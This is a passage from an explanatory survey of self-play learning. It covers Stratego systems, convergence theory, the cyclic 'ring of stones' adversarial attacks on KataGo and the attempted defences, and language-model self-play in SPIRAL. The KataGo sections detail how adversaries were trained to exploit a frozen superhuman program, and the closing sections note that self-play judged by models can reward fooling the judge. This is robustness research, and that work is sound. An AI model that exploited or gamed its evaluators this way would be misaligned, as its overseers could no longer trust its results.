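Sokota and colleagues built Ataraxos, a later Stratego system, around this relation. They start with a strong pull and large updates, then reduce both during training. The network that moves the pieces is pulled toward a fixed reference policy, which picks a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for that piece. A second network, which arranges the pieces before the game, gets an entropy bonus instead.

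Reducing the pull too slowly left the system's play underdeveloped. When the pull faded too fast, the system improved quickly at first, but its choices then became too predictable, which left it little capacity to learn and often made it easy to exploit.

Ataraxos also searches during play. A third network, trained on self-play games, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, the system samples many possible arrangements from this network and simulates play after each candidate move for up to 40 turns. It then applies one more magnetic mirror descent update to its policy at the current position and samples its move from the updated policy. Always playing the most visited move, as AlphaGo could in Go, would make a Stratego player predictable.

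In 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, losing 1 and drawing 4. The games took place over three weeks to give Niemeijer time to look for weaknesses. He earned extra money for every win and draw, and he knew that the system would not adapt to him. Games played this way test exploitability better than a single match does, but they do not replace testing against a network trained to beat Ataraxos.

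Sokota and colleagues trained the two playing networks in one week on 16 graphics processors, using about 1/500 of DeepNash's computation by cost and 1/30 of its games. They attribute the saving to a faster simulator and to learning more from each game. The comparison doesn't show how much the fading pull contributed, because the networks and much else also changed.

A moving or fading reference may not be necessary for superhuman play with hidden information. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network to play a real-time strategy game by plain policy-gradient self-play, with a reward based only on whether it won or lost. After seven days on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, though they still won 26 and 36 percent of their games. Averaging the network's recent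 weights consistently produced better play than using the latest weights.

### Optimistic updates

Learners can also reach an equilibrium without any reference, by anticipating the opponent's next move. An optimistic update assumes that the gradient will change in the next step by as much as it changed in the last one. It therefore replaces the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. In the earlier game over the product *xy*, the rule is

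x_new = x − η(2y − y_previous)  and  y_new = y + η(2x − x_previous)

Each optimistic step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by a factor that soon settles at

(1 + √(1 − 4η²)) / 2

which is roughly 1 − η² when η is small, compared with 1 + η² for plain steps. The correction therefore replaces a slow outward spiral with an inward one of about the same speed. With η = 0.1 and a start at distance 1, the players are at distance 0.61 after 100 steps and 0.006 after 1,000.

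For games with a payoff table, optimistic gradient descent-ascent applies the same idea to the probabilities and resets any that leave the valid range. Optimistic multiplicative weights uses the corrected payoffs in its exponents. Under suitable conditions, the last iterate of each method converges to an equilibrium, but one method can be much faster than the other.

### A running average as the reference

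Savcı (2026), in *GARIP*, combines an optimistic step with a reference that moves continuously. GARIP first takes an optimistic multiplicative-weights step to a temporary policy π_temp. It then mixes in the average π̄ of all the policies so far:

π_new = (1 − β)π_temp + βπ̄

The default β is 0.02. If the policy stops changing, the average eventually catches up with it and the pull disappears. GARIP can therefore reach a true equilibrium without reducing β, whereas a fixed reference would keep pulling the policy away from that equilibrium.

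The table compares methods at their default settings. The first two results are the exploitability of the final policy after 5,000 steps, and the last result is the win rate of a new opponent trained to beat a frozen neural network at Connect Four.

| Method | Reference | Rock-paper-scissors | Random 10×10 games | Connect Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | None | 1.999 | 2.522 | 79% |
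| Optimistic mirror descent | None | 0.0004 | 0.0634 | – |
| Magnetic mirror descent | Fixed | 0.0000 | 0.1207 | 76% |
| R-NaD | Periodic copy | 0.0012 | 0.0944 | 44% |
| GARIP | Running average | 0.0003 | 0.0028 | 43% |

In rock-paper-scissors, plain self-play ends almost as exploitable as a policy can be. Magnetic mirror descent scores perfectly there because its uniform reference happens to be the equilibrium, but it does much worse in the random games. The difference between GARIP and R-NaD in the random games comes largely from the settings. Savcı reports that R-NaD matches GARIP once R-NaD's strength and reset period are tuned, and claims only that GARIP is less sensitive to those choices.

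With neural networks, GARIP averages recent weights and pulls the policy toward the averaged network. In both GARIP and R-NaD, the reference can become so outdated that it pulls the learner back to an exploitable policy. An R-NaD reference that resets every 200 updates is 100 updates old on average and about 200 at its oldest. A running average can have the same mean age without ever getting as old as 200 updates. In the Coin Game, a small two-player test environment, a newly trained opponent came out ahead in 10 of 40 R-NaD runs with a 200-update reset period and in none of 40 GARIP runs with the same mean age. Resetting every 100 updates eliminated R-NaD's failures. Across all the settings Savcı tried, R-NaD failed in 32 percent of runs and GARIP in 25 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

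These experiments don't establish how GARIP compares with DeepNash, because Savcı used R-NaD with constant settings rather than DeepNash's full training schedule. The proof that GARIP converges applies only when training starts near the equilibrium, and with a large β, GARIP sometimes stalled at an exploitability of about 0.1.

A reference can also make a player worse. In Animal Shogi, a small version of Japanese chess, a newly trained opponent beat plain self-play in 25 percent of games, compared with 43 percent for GARIP and 52 percent for R-NaD. Plain self-play also beat both in direct matches. Its exploitability fell steadily during training, so Savcı concludes that there was no cycling for the reference to correct. In Connect Four and Othello, plain self-play's exploitability stayed high, and the moving references helped.

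All three games have perfect information, like Go, so perfect information alone doesn't guarantee that policy-gradient self-play makes steady progress. But a flat exploitability curve is weak evidence of cycling, because a network that has failed to learn could also produce one. Savcı gives that explanation for Hex, where a new opponent beat every method at least 89 percent of the time.

A player can also play the average policy during training. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) uses this approach to turn guarantees for the average policy into guarantees for the policy actually played. A hidden learner updates as usual, while the player uses the running average of the hidden policies. Expected payoffs are linear in the opponent's policy, so the learner can work out its payoffs against the opponent's hidden policy by comparing the payoffs from successive averages.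 Averaging policies is easy when they are stored as tables of probabilities, but representing the average with a neural network remains a problem.

### Learners that cannot forget

Optimistic multiplicative weights converges in theory, but *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Kroer and colleagues, 2024) proves that convergence can be arbitrarily slow. The proof uses a game with two moves per player and a small number δ. The table shows how much the row player loses.

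| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| First row | ½ + δ | ½ |
| Second row | 0 | 1 |

In equilibrium, the row player picks the first row with probability 1/(1 + δ), which is 99 percent when δ is 0.01. Early in training, the column player favours the second column, so the row player accumulates a large advantage for the first row. While the row player sticks to that row, the column player gains only δ by switching to the first column, so it drifts there slowly. When the second row becomes better, that advantage takes many rounds to cancel, so the column player drifts well past the equilibrium. Even after about 1/δ rounds, the exploitability is above a constant that doesn't depend on δ.

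Optimistic gradient descent-ascent avoids this because it doesn't keep a running total of past payoffs. Once a move has probability 1, the method discards further evidence in the move's favour, so it doesn't have to cancel that evidence later. The method's exploitability after T rounds falls at least as fast as 1/√T, up to a constant that depends only on the number of moves and the size of the payoffs. Cai and colleagues show that several other standard methods are as slow as optimistic multiplicative weights because they also base each new policy on accumulated totals.

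Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, trace the delay to equilibria that give some move a very small probability. Such equilibria can keep the players for a long time near the edge of the space of mixtures, where the correction that pulls them inward almost vanishes. If the equilibrium uses every move and the smallest probability is δ, the time needed can grow exponentially in 1/δ. In a game with 100 moves, at least one move must have a probability of 1 percent or less, so 1/δ is at least 100.

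Lazarsfeld and colleagues also prove that, in games with two moves per player, the best policy reached during training has exploitability of order 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors. A developer could keep that policy instead of the last one, but finding it requires measuring exploitability, which is impractical in large games.

### Learning from payoffs alone

Most of these convergence results assume that a player knows the expected payoff of every move against the opponent's current mixture. In practice, a player may see only the payoff of the move it made. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) shows that if two such players cannot communicate or see each other's moves, it is harder to guarantee that the last policy converges than that the average does.

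The example is a game in which the first player must discover a small unknown number ε, while the second player's equilibrium policy is to choose evenly between two moves. Against an even split, both of the first player's moves earn the same whatever ε is, so the first player learns nothing about it. If the second player departs from an even split by *h*, the first player's moves differ in payoff by an amount proportional to *hε*. Detecting this difference through the noise takes on the order of 1/(*hε*)² rounds. If only the average policy has to be close to equilibrium, the second player can keep *h* large, and about 1/ε² rounds are enough. If the policy in every late round must be within about ε of equilibrium, *h* must be about as small as ε, and the number of rounds grows to about 1/ε⁴.

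| Guarantee | What players see | Best rate | Rounds for a tenfold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average policy | Own payoffs | T^(−1/2) | 100 times as many |
| Last policy, in expectation | Own payoffs | T^(−1/3) | 1,000 times as many |
| Last policy, with high probability | Own payoffs | T^(−1/4) | 10,000 times as many |
| Last policy, with high probability | Payoffs and opponent's moves | T^(−1/2) | 100 times as many |

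*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, April 2026) gives the first algorithm that achieves the T^(−1/4) rate at every round without being given the length of training in advance. It also extends the algorithm to games with several turns.

The last row of the table comes from *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026). A player who sees the opponent's moves can estimate the payoff table and solve a regularized version of the game. In a game with *d* moves per player, the number of rounds this method needs to reach exploitability ε grows in proportion to *d*⁴/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. Four months later, *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) reduced this to *d*/ε²,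 again ignoring logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do substantially better.

The slower rates are less of a concern in self-play, because a developer who runs both players can record both players' moves. The obstacle is the number of possible moves. The theorems are about payoff tables, and Zhang's guarantee requires more rounds than there are moves. If a move is a whole paragraph written by a language model, training will never come close to that many rounds. The convergence proofs for R-NaD, magnetic mirror descent and optimistic updates also apply to payoff tables or exact descriptions of a game. The evidence that references help neural networks comes from experiments such as DeepNash, Ataraxos and GARIP.

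### Which equilibrium the policy reaches

Many games have more than one equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, they all have the same value and an exploitability of zero, but the players' behaviour can differ between them. In Kuhn poker, for example, the first player can bluff with the lowest card at any rate from zero to one third, provided it adjusts the rest of its play to match.

Leal found that the training method determines which equilibrium a learner reaches. With a uniform reference policy, R-NaD reaches the most random equilibrium or comes very close to it. In Kuhn poker it bluffed 18 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for CFR+, a standard poker algorithm that averages policies. In 162 randomly generated games where both methods converged, R-NaD always reached the most random equilibrium, while CFR+ usually reached a less random one. Which equilibrium a method reached made little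 difference to the payoffs, even against flawed opponents.

*Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (Leal, 2026) uses the reference policy to choose an equilibrium. Leal started the reference at the desired equilibrium in five small games and let training update it as usual. The learner stayed close to that equilibrium, with a mean error of 0.007 in the probability used to identify it. But in one game, the learner reached a different equilibrium, with a probability of 0.186 instead of the requested 0.32.

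Networks with fewer than 800 parameters behaved similarly in Kuhn poker, the only game in which Leal tested them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback often uses the same kind of pull to keep a language model close to its starting version. Leal suggests that this pull may also influence which of several equally good behaviours the model learns, but did not run experiments on language models.

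## KataGo: a superhuman Go program beaten by a weak opponent

Researchers have repeatedly trained networks to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which learns by AlphaZero-style self-play. Neither DeepNash nor Ataraxos faced such an opponent in its published matches.

The method comes from work on much weaker players. In 2020 Adam Gleave and colleagues took simulated humanoids that had learned a zero-sum game by self-play, stopped their training and trained new opponents against them. They called the new opponents adversarial policies, meaning policies that win by making a particular opponent play badly. In simulated robot environments, an adversary can often win by provoking small changes in its victim's movements. But the humanoids performed below human level, so they may have lost simply because they were weak players.

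A team that included Gleave addressed this doubt in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by attacking KataGo. KataGo's network is competitive with top professionals even without search. The team estimates that with 128 visits (tree-search simulations) per move, KataGo is stronger than any human.

### Training against a frozen program

The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read the network's weights. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. Its tree search worked like AlphaZero's on its own turns and sampled a move from KataGo's network on KataGo's turns. This underestimates KataGo's strength when KataGo also searches, but simulating that search in full would have multiplied the computation required.

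The adversary began with random weights, so at first it would have lost every game against a strong opponent. The team therefore started it against early versions of KataGo that played without search. Whenever its win rate passed a threshold, they moved it to a later version or gave KataGo more search visits per move.

The first adversary was trained for 20 GPU days, 0.13 percent of the compute used to train KataGo, and won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo without search. It secured one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 percent and passed. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer rules, KataGo got no points for areas that still contained the adversary's stray stones, so it lost.

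This resembles the blind spot that Timbers and colleagues found in their AlphaZero copy, and it is open to the same objection about dead stones. The team had switched off KataGo's options for human-style play, so it lost under the rules it had trained on. The trick stopped working once KataGo had 32 visits per move. When the team barred KataGo from passing while it still had moves to make outside its own secure territory, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

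They then trained a second adversary against this patched KataGo, raising KataGo's search during training to 131,072 visits per move. Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU days, about 14 percent of their estimate for training KataGo. It learned to exploit a weakness unrelated to passing.

### The ring of stones

In Go, the empty points touching a group of connected stones are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling them all. The adversary places a small group that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it with stones that join up into a ring. While KataGo plays elsewhere, the adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside and then captures it. This is called the cyclic attack because of the ring's shape, and the name does not refer to a strategic cycle.

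In one game that the team's Go expert analysed, KataGo put its chance of winning above 90 percent before move 10. The adversary began setting up the inner group at move 20 and started the encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a person might find after playing for a few months. In a typical game, KataGo's estimate stays above 99 percent for most of the game and collapses just before the capture, often only one move before it.

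The attack works even when KataGo searches heavily. Using 600 visits per move, the adversary won every game against KataGo without search and 97 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move. KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games with 10 million visits per move, which take more than an hour on a good home computer.

More search helps to some extent. In ten positions that were KataGo's last chance to save a game, it chose a losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a correct move in eight. But the adversary adapted when it trained against stronger search. Its later traps became inescapable about eight moves before the capture instead of six, so KataGo had to search further ahead to detect them. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

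These win rates give a lower bound on exploitability. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, an opponent that wins 97 percent of games earns an average of 0.94 per game. KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits, averaged over playing Black and White, is therefore at least 0.94, close to the maximum of 1. The amount of compute used to train the adversary is a better measure of how serious the weakness is.

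### A cycle that runs from champion to beginner

The adversary is bad at Go. A novice on the team beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team also put it on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Its search modelled these opponents as KataGo, which may have lost it some games, though the team doubts that a better model of human players would have changed much.

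The adversary beats KataGo, amateurs beat the adversary, and KataGo beats amateurs. This is a strategic cycle involving one of the strongest Go players in existence. Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning-top hypothesis predicts that cycles become rarer near the top of the skill range. The hypothesis may still be right about games between strong players, but here a player near the bottom beats one near the top.

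Elo ratings cannot describe a weak player that beats superhuman programs. The adversary had trained only against KataGo, yet it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, both at superhuman settings. In a discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a member of the team calculated that someone who won 3.5 percent of games against the world's top-rated player, the adversary's rate against ELF OpenGo, would rank among the top 250 professionals.

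A stronger KataGo network could also be more vulnerable to attack than a weaker one. Midway through its training, the adversary had learned an earlier trick against large groups with few liberties. Its win rate rose against the latest KataGo network without search and fell against a much earlier, weaker one. The team's expert saw no sign that the weaker network understood the trap. When ahead, that network made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group.

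People can carry out the cyclic attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the adversary's game records and won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on the same server, without computer help. He then gave the bot 3, 5 and 9 free stones at the start and won each time. A human professional given nine stones would beat practically any opponent. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move, and other people have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

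Professionals and enthusiasts had practised against KataGo and used it to analyse their games for years, but apparently none of them had exploited the ring. Their use had not tested the program as thoroughly as training an opponent against it did.

### Adding attack positions to KataGo's training

David Wu, KataGo's creator, began repairing it in December 2022. He collected positions from the adversary's games, added variations by hand, and had 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games start from them. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo network using only 32 visits. The adversary's developers then trained it for another 1,155 GPU days against repaired networks, and it won 47 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings.

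Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether any straightforward defence would work. They consider Go an unusually favourable setting for a defence because the programs are far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the first weakness to repair is clear enough to explain to a beginner. They wanted a program that would not lose through mistakes a human would easily avoid, and that no opponent could learn to beat reliably with a small amount of training.

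They first tested KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had trained on attack positions for more than twice as long as the May 2023 network. By then, the share of games starting from such positions had grown to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary no longer won any games, but further training against the repaired program raised its win rate to 92 percent. It used a slight variation on its old strategy, with a larger, oblong ring. Against the May 2024 network, the retrained adversary won 75 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 percent at 65,536.

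Tseng and colleagues report that this recovery took 8 percent as much computation as the defence. The comparison is imperfect because the defence figure covers all of KataGo's training over the period, and well over 99 percent of its games had nothing to do with rings. But the recovery also took little computation in absolute terms. By their totals, the last step, from the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network to the one that beat the May 2024 network, took about 290 GPU days.

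To look for other kinds of attack, they also took an early version of the adversary that had not yet learned to use rings and trained it against the December 2023 network. It won 91 percent of games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. KataGo plays as if it could capture one stone back, but doing so would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. The adversary uses the delay to rescue a group that had looked dead. KataGo had trained under this rule, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids. Even without the rule, the gift would not have helped KataGo. More search protects against this attack better than against rings.

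### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Training on hand-picked positions teaches KataGo to stop only attacks that people have already seen. Tseng and colleagues therefore alternated between training KataGo and training the adversary, starting with the unrepaired 2022 network and the original adversary. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo until its results against the latest adversary stopped improving, then froze it and trained the adversary against it. KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them.

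An arms race like this could easily have cycled. One contributor to the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* had predicted that KataGo would learn to guard against rings in the top left corner, the adversary would switch to the top right, and KataGo would learn to guard against rings there but forget the first lesson, with the cycle repeating forever.

With at least 16 visits per move, each version of KataGo typically beat the adversary it had just trained against and all the earlier ones, and each adversary generally beat all the earlier versions of KataGo, so the training did not go in cycles. KataGo probably kept its ability to beat old adversaries because its window of training games was large enough to include every previous round. The adversaries trained for much longer, so games from earlier rounds dropped out of their window, but they still beat the old networks.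 This suggests that their newer attacks also worked against older defences.

Play therefore didn't cycle, and a plot of either side's results against its past opponents would have shown steady progress. But the final KataGo network was still exploitable, and the ninth adversary won 59 percent of games against it at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues trained this adversary for longer than the others, and it also beat the versions of KataGo that had appeared to resist their own adversaries. They conclude that those versions were no safer, and that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training.

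Tseng and colleagues then tested the final network against a fresh opponent. They trained the early adversary that had not discovered rings directly against the final network, skipping the versions in between. It learned a new form of the cyclic attack and won 81 percent of games at 512 visits, after less than 5 percent of the computation that had gone into the final network. After 500 GPU days it was already winning more than 60 percent at 256 visits.

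But it won 4 percent of games at 4,096 visits, and further training did not help. Another new adversary, which started from the finished original attack, also failed against deep search. The original adversary had made the same jump quickly against the unrepaired KataGo. The nine rounds therefore gave KataGo real protection against opponents trained outside the series, as long as it searched deeply.

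The 5 percent figure also understates the attack's computation relative to the defence, because most of the final network's computation went into KataGo's original training. The nine rounds added about 6,600 GPU days, including training the adversaries, and the fresh adversary took 1,401, about a fifth of that.

The training that protected the network also made it weaker in ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the hardened network lost 66 percent of its games to the network it had started from. Tseng and colleagues had accepted some loss of strength in advance, and used a much larger share of attack games than Wu had in KataGo's main training.

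The table shows the adversaries' win rates at different amounts of search by KataGo. The last column gives each adversary's training compute as a percentage of its victim's. The original adversary's figure is 10 percent rather than 14 because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute.

| KataGo-style network under attack | Adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Adversary's computation as a share of victim's |
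|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no repair | Original cyclic attack | – | 97% | – | 10% |
| December 2023, attack positions | Two-stone gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| December 2023, attack positions | Retrained cyclic attack | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024, attack positions | Retrained cyclic attack | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary in the series | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
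| After nine rounds | Fresh adversary | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Transformer | Retrained cyclic attack | – | – | 78% | 467% |

### A different kind of network

All the programs known to be vulnerable to rings probably use convolutional networks, which process the board in many layers. In each layer, every point receives information only from its immediate neighbours, so these networks may have difficulty recognising a large ring as a whole. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, every point can receive information directly from every other point. If convolution were the cause of the weakness, a transformer should be less vulnerable.

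Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer from scratch on its own self-play games. It trained more slowly than a convolutional network and was weaker for the same computing time. With 32,768 visits per move, it won two of three games against professionals. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, rates it just short of superhuman.

A retrained version of the cyclic adversary beat the transformer in 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits. That adversary had used more than four times as much computation as the transformer, mostly inherited from the original attack on KataGo, so this result shows that the weakness exists but not that finding it takes little computation. Even the original adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5 percent of its games against this one at 512 visits, when an opponent at beginner level should win none. The transformer also misjudged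 rings on boards as small as 11 by 11.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution does not cause the vulnerability, though they allow that a much deeper transformer might avoid it. They also cite concurrent work on a network that mixes convolution with transformer layers. This network handled a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable.

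### Why the ring is hard to learn

One explanation is that self-play almost never produces the relevant positions. In the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu estimated that large rings not already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 0.1 percent of games. In professional play, a notable case turns up only every few years. Within two months of adding ring positions to a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's games, he saw dramatic changes in how the network judged many such positions, which fits the idea that it had lacked examples.

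Wu's second explanation, in the same discussion, concerns what the network learned in the absence of cyclic groups. To judge whether a group is in danger, the network has to count its liberties. A simple way to do this with local steps is for each stone in a chain to pass a running total to the next. A stone receives the number of liberties to the east from its east neighbour, adds any of its own, and passes the sum west. Other stones do the same in the opposite direction. In a chain with four liberties, this method gives the right count.

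If the two ends of the chain join, the messages keep circulating and the network counts the same liberties again. Four liberties become eight after a second circuit, so a group close to capture looks safe. To avoid double counting, the network would have to track which stones it had already counted, which would use more of its capacity and help in fewer than one game in a thousand. Small rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, cause no trouble because they occur constantly and a few layers can take in the whole shape.

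Wu was more than 70 percent confident that something like this happens. He points out that KataGo's mistake disappears when he edits a position to break the ring, even if the inner group stays surrounded. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that changing a single stone to break a ring altered the network's internal activity most clearly in a few channels of its 26th layer. Training on attack positions changed the same channels in a similar way. These results show that the network responds to the ring itself, but not that those channels count liberties.

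The transformer result counts against the part of Wu's account that depends on convolution. It does not contradict the rest, because a transformer can also learn a shortcut that works on chains and fails on rings if its games hardly ever contain large rings. Wu had said beforehand that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

Too few examples can explain KataGo's original weakness, but they less easily explain why it kept losing after the repairs. During the nine rounds, almost a fifth of KataGo's games were against an opponent that specialised in rings. It learned to beat each of those opponents and then lost to the next, whose rings differed in size, position or the shape of the group inside. These differences hardly matter to a person, and the same simple defence works against all the rings. KataGo seems to have learned each kind of ring separately. Tseng and colleagues name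 two gaps, which are that a defence generalizes poorly from the attacks it has seen and that those attacks are not diverse enough.

The evidence best fits a combination of these explanations. Self-play rarely produces large rings, so the network learns a simple rule that fails on them, and extra training corrects the rule only for rings like those it has practised on. The experiments do not show whether this failure to generalize is a fault of AlphaZero-style training or of deep learning in general, since every network tested had learned mainly by self-play.

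### Untested remedies and newer networks

Defending against any one fixed attack took little compute compared with finding it. Tseng and colleagues therefore think a Go program might become fully robust if it trained against enough different attacks. Finding that many would require a much faster way to train adversaries. They suggest making the attacker's task easier, for instance by letting it alter the network's internal activations directly instead of having to find moves with the same effect.

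"Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?" also proposes training with policy-space response oracles or the method behind DeepNash, which might discover rings of stones during training and remove the weakness. The paper's nine rounds of adversarial training give some reason for caution about both, since these methods mainly address forgetting and cycling, and KataGo did neither. It lacked opponents that would build unfamiliar rings against it, so the exploiters in AlphaStar's league may be a more relevant model.

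The last proposal is to let the defender keep learning while it is in use. All the adversaries described here trained against a frozen program, so they had as many attempts as they needed. A program that updated itself as attacks appeared would be harder to attack because it would change while the adversary was training.

Nobody appears to have published a successful defence since, though KataGo itself has changed a good deal. Its training site records the first official release with transformer support on July 29, 2026, and the switch to transformers in self-play from late August. The site describes the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones, but its announcements do not mention the cyclic attack, and there seems to be no public test of these networks against it. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained was much smaller and weaker, so its failure is at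 most weak evidence that the new networks are vulnerable too.

The site's Elo ratings aren't enough to show whether a network has a blind spot, mainly because networks that share one rarely exploit it against each other. The ratings come from more than two million games among a variety of KataGo networks, chosen partly to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects. According to the site, playing only other KataGo networks may still inflate the ratings slightly.

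### Shin Jin-seo's match

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul, in a series marking ten years since AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. Shin played with a two-stone handicap, a head start worth about 18 points. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin chose two stones because people cannot beat AI in an even game and three stones would have made him the favourite.

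Shin resigned the first game on July 17 after 245 moves. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026) reports that his estimated chance of winning had briefly exceeded 99 percent before a mistake in the lower right corner. He won the second game by 4.5 points on July 19 and the third by 11.5 on July 21.

The time limits also favoured Shin. According to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he had five hours, followed by 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop calculating while he thought. Many experts had still thought that winning even one game would be a good result for him, and some analysts had thought he might need six handicap stones. Shin told The Korea Times (2026) that he could not say with confidence that he would consistently beat KataGo with two.

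Shin had studied KataGo for months, but reports of the games describe sound play and do not mention a trap involving a ring of stones. In the second game he chose a long standard opening sequence that settled a quarter of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up. He also attacked in the centre when he thought he had enough time to calculate. In the third game he concentrated on securing territory.

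The match measures average strength, meaning how well KataGo plays when its opponent is also trying to play good Go. At 20 seconds a move, the best human is roughly two stones weaker, though three games are too few for a precise estimate. The cyclic attack measures worst-case strength, and KataGo is weaker than a human who uses it. Pelrine, a much weaker player than Shin, gave a KataGo bot a nine-stone handicap and won.

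KataGo probably did not search deeply enough in the match to rule out such an attack. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that KataGo could consider 26,000 variations in its 20 seconds. If a variation is roughly a visit, that is between 4,096 and 65,536 visits. At both settings, the May 2024 network lost most of its no-handicap games to an adversary trained to trap rings.

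## Language models playing against themselves: games, preferences and debate

When an adversary captured KataGo's ring of stones, the rules of Go determined who had won. Few of the tasks people give language models have such rules. To train a language model by self-play, a developer can have it play games with exact rules or have a person or another model pick the winner. Human and model judges make mistakes, and self-play can reward a model for causing them.

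### SPIRAL: small games with exact rules

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, kept the exact rules. They trained language models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game, hoping that reasoning practised there would carry over to mathematics and science questions. One model plays both sides, with a prompt that assigns its role. On each turn it writes out its reasoning and then a move. The game program determines the result and assigns a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

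The learning rule is REINFORCE, which left the equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors, with one addition. For each role in each game, SPIRAL keeps a running average *b* of past rewards, called a baseline, and subtracts it from the new reward *R*:

b ← αb + (1 − α)R  and  A = R − b

Here α sets how slowly the average changes, and the update uses the difference *A*. Suppose that in tic-tac-toe the first player averages 0.4 and the second −0.4, because moving first is an advantage. A single baseline for both roles would be near zero, so a win would count the same for either player. With separate baselines, a win counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average direction of the update, but it reduces the random variation around it.

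Without separate baselines, the model's reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing within the first 100 to 200 updates, and it wrote little more than its move. Its average score on reasoning tests fell from 44 to 40 percent. With separate baselines, it kept writing 1,300 to 1,500 characters, and its score rose from 40 to 47 percent.

The table gives average scores on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning. The middle column shows the effect of imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

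| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play on three games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The large gains are all in base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to produce orderly, finished answers, which ordinary later training also teaches. But the opponent also mattered, since training against random moves did not help and training against a fixed Gemini model helped less than self-play did.

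Liu, Yu and colleagues also report that the self-play model won 51 to 52 percent of its games against itself from 16 steps earlier, which they take as a sign that the challenge kept growing. A flat win rate against recent versions also fits a learner that is cycling or has stalled. Games against an outside model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, are better evidence of progress. The smallest model's win rate against it rose from 18 to 54 percent in tic-tac-toe, from 22 to 54 percent in Kuhn poker and from 16 to 33 percent in the negotiation game. Measuring exploitability would be a stricter test, and Kuhn poker is small enough to calculate it exactly.

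The model can't win these games by fooling a judge. However, the rules only define winning at poker, and getting better at poker won't necessarily make the model better at algebra.

### When majorities go in circles

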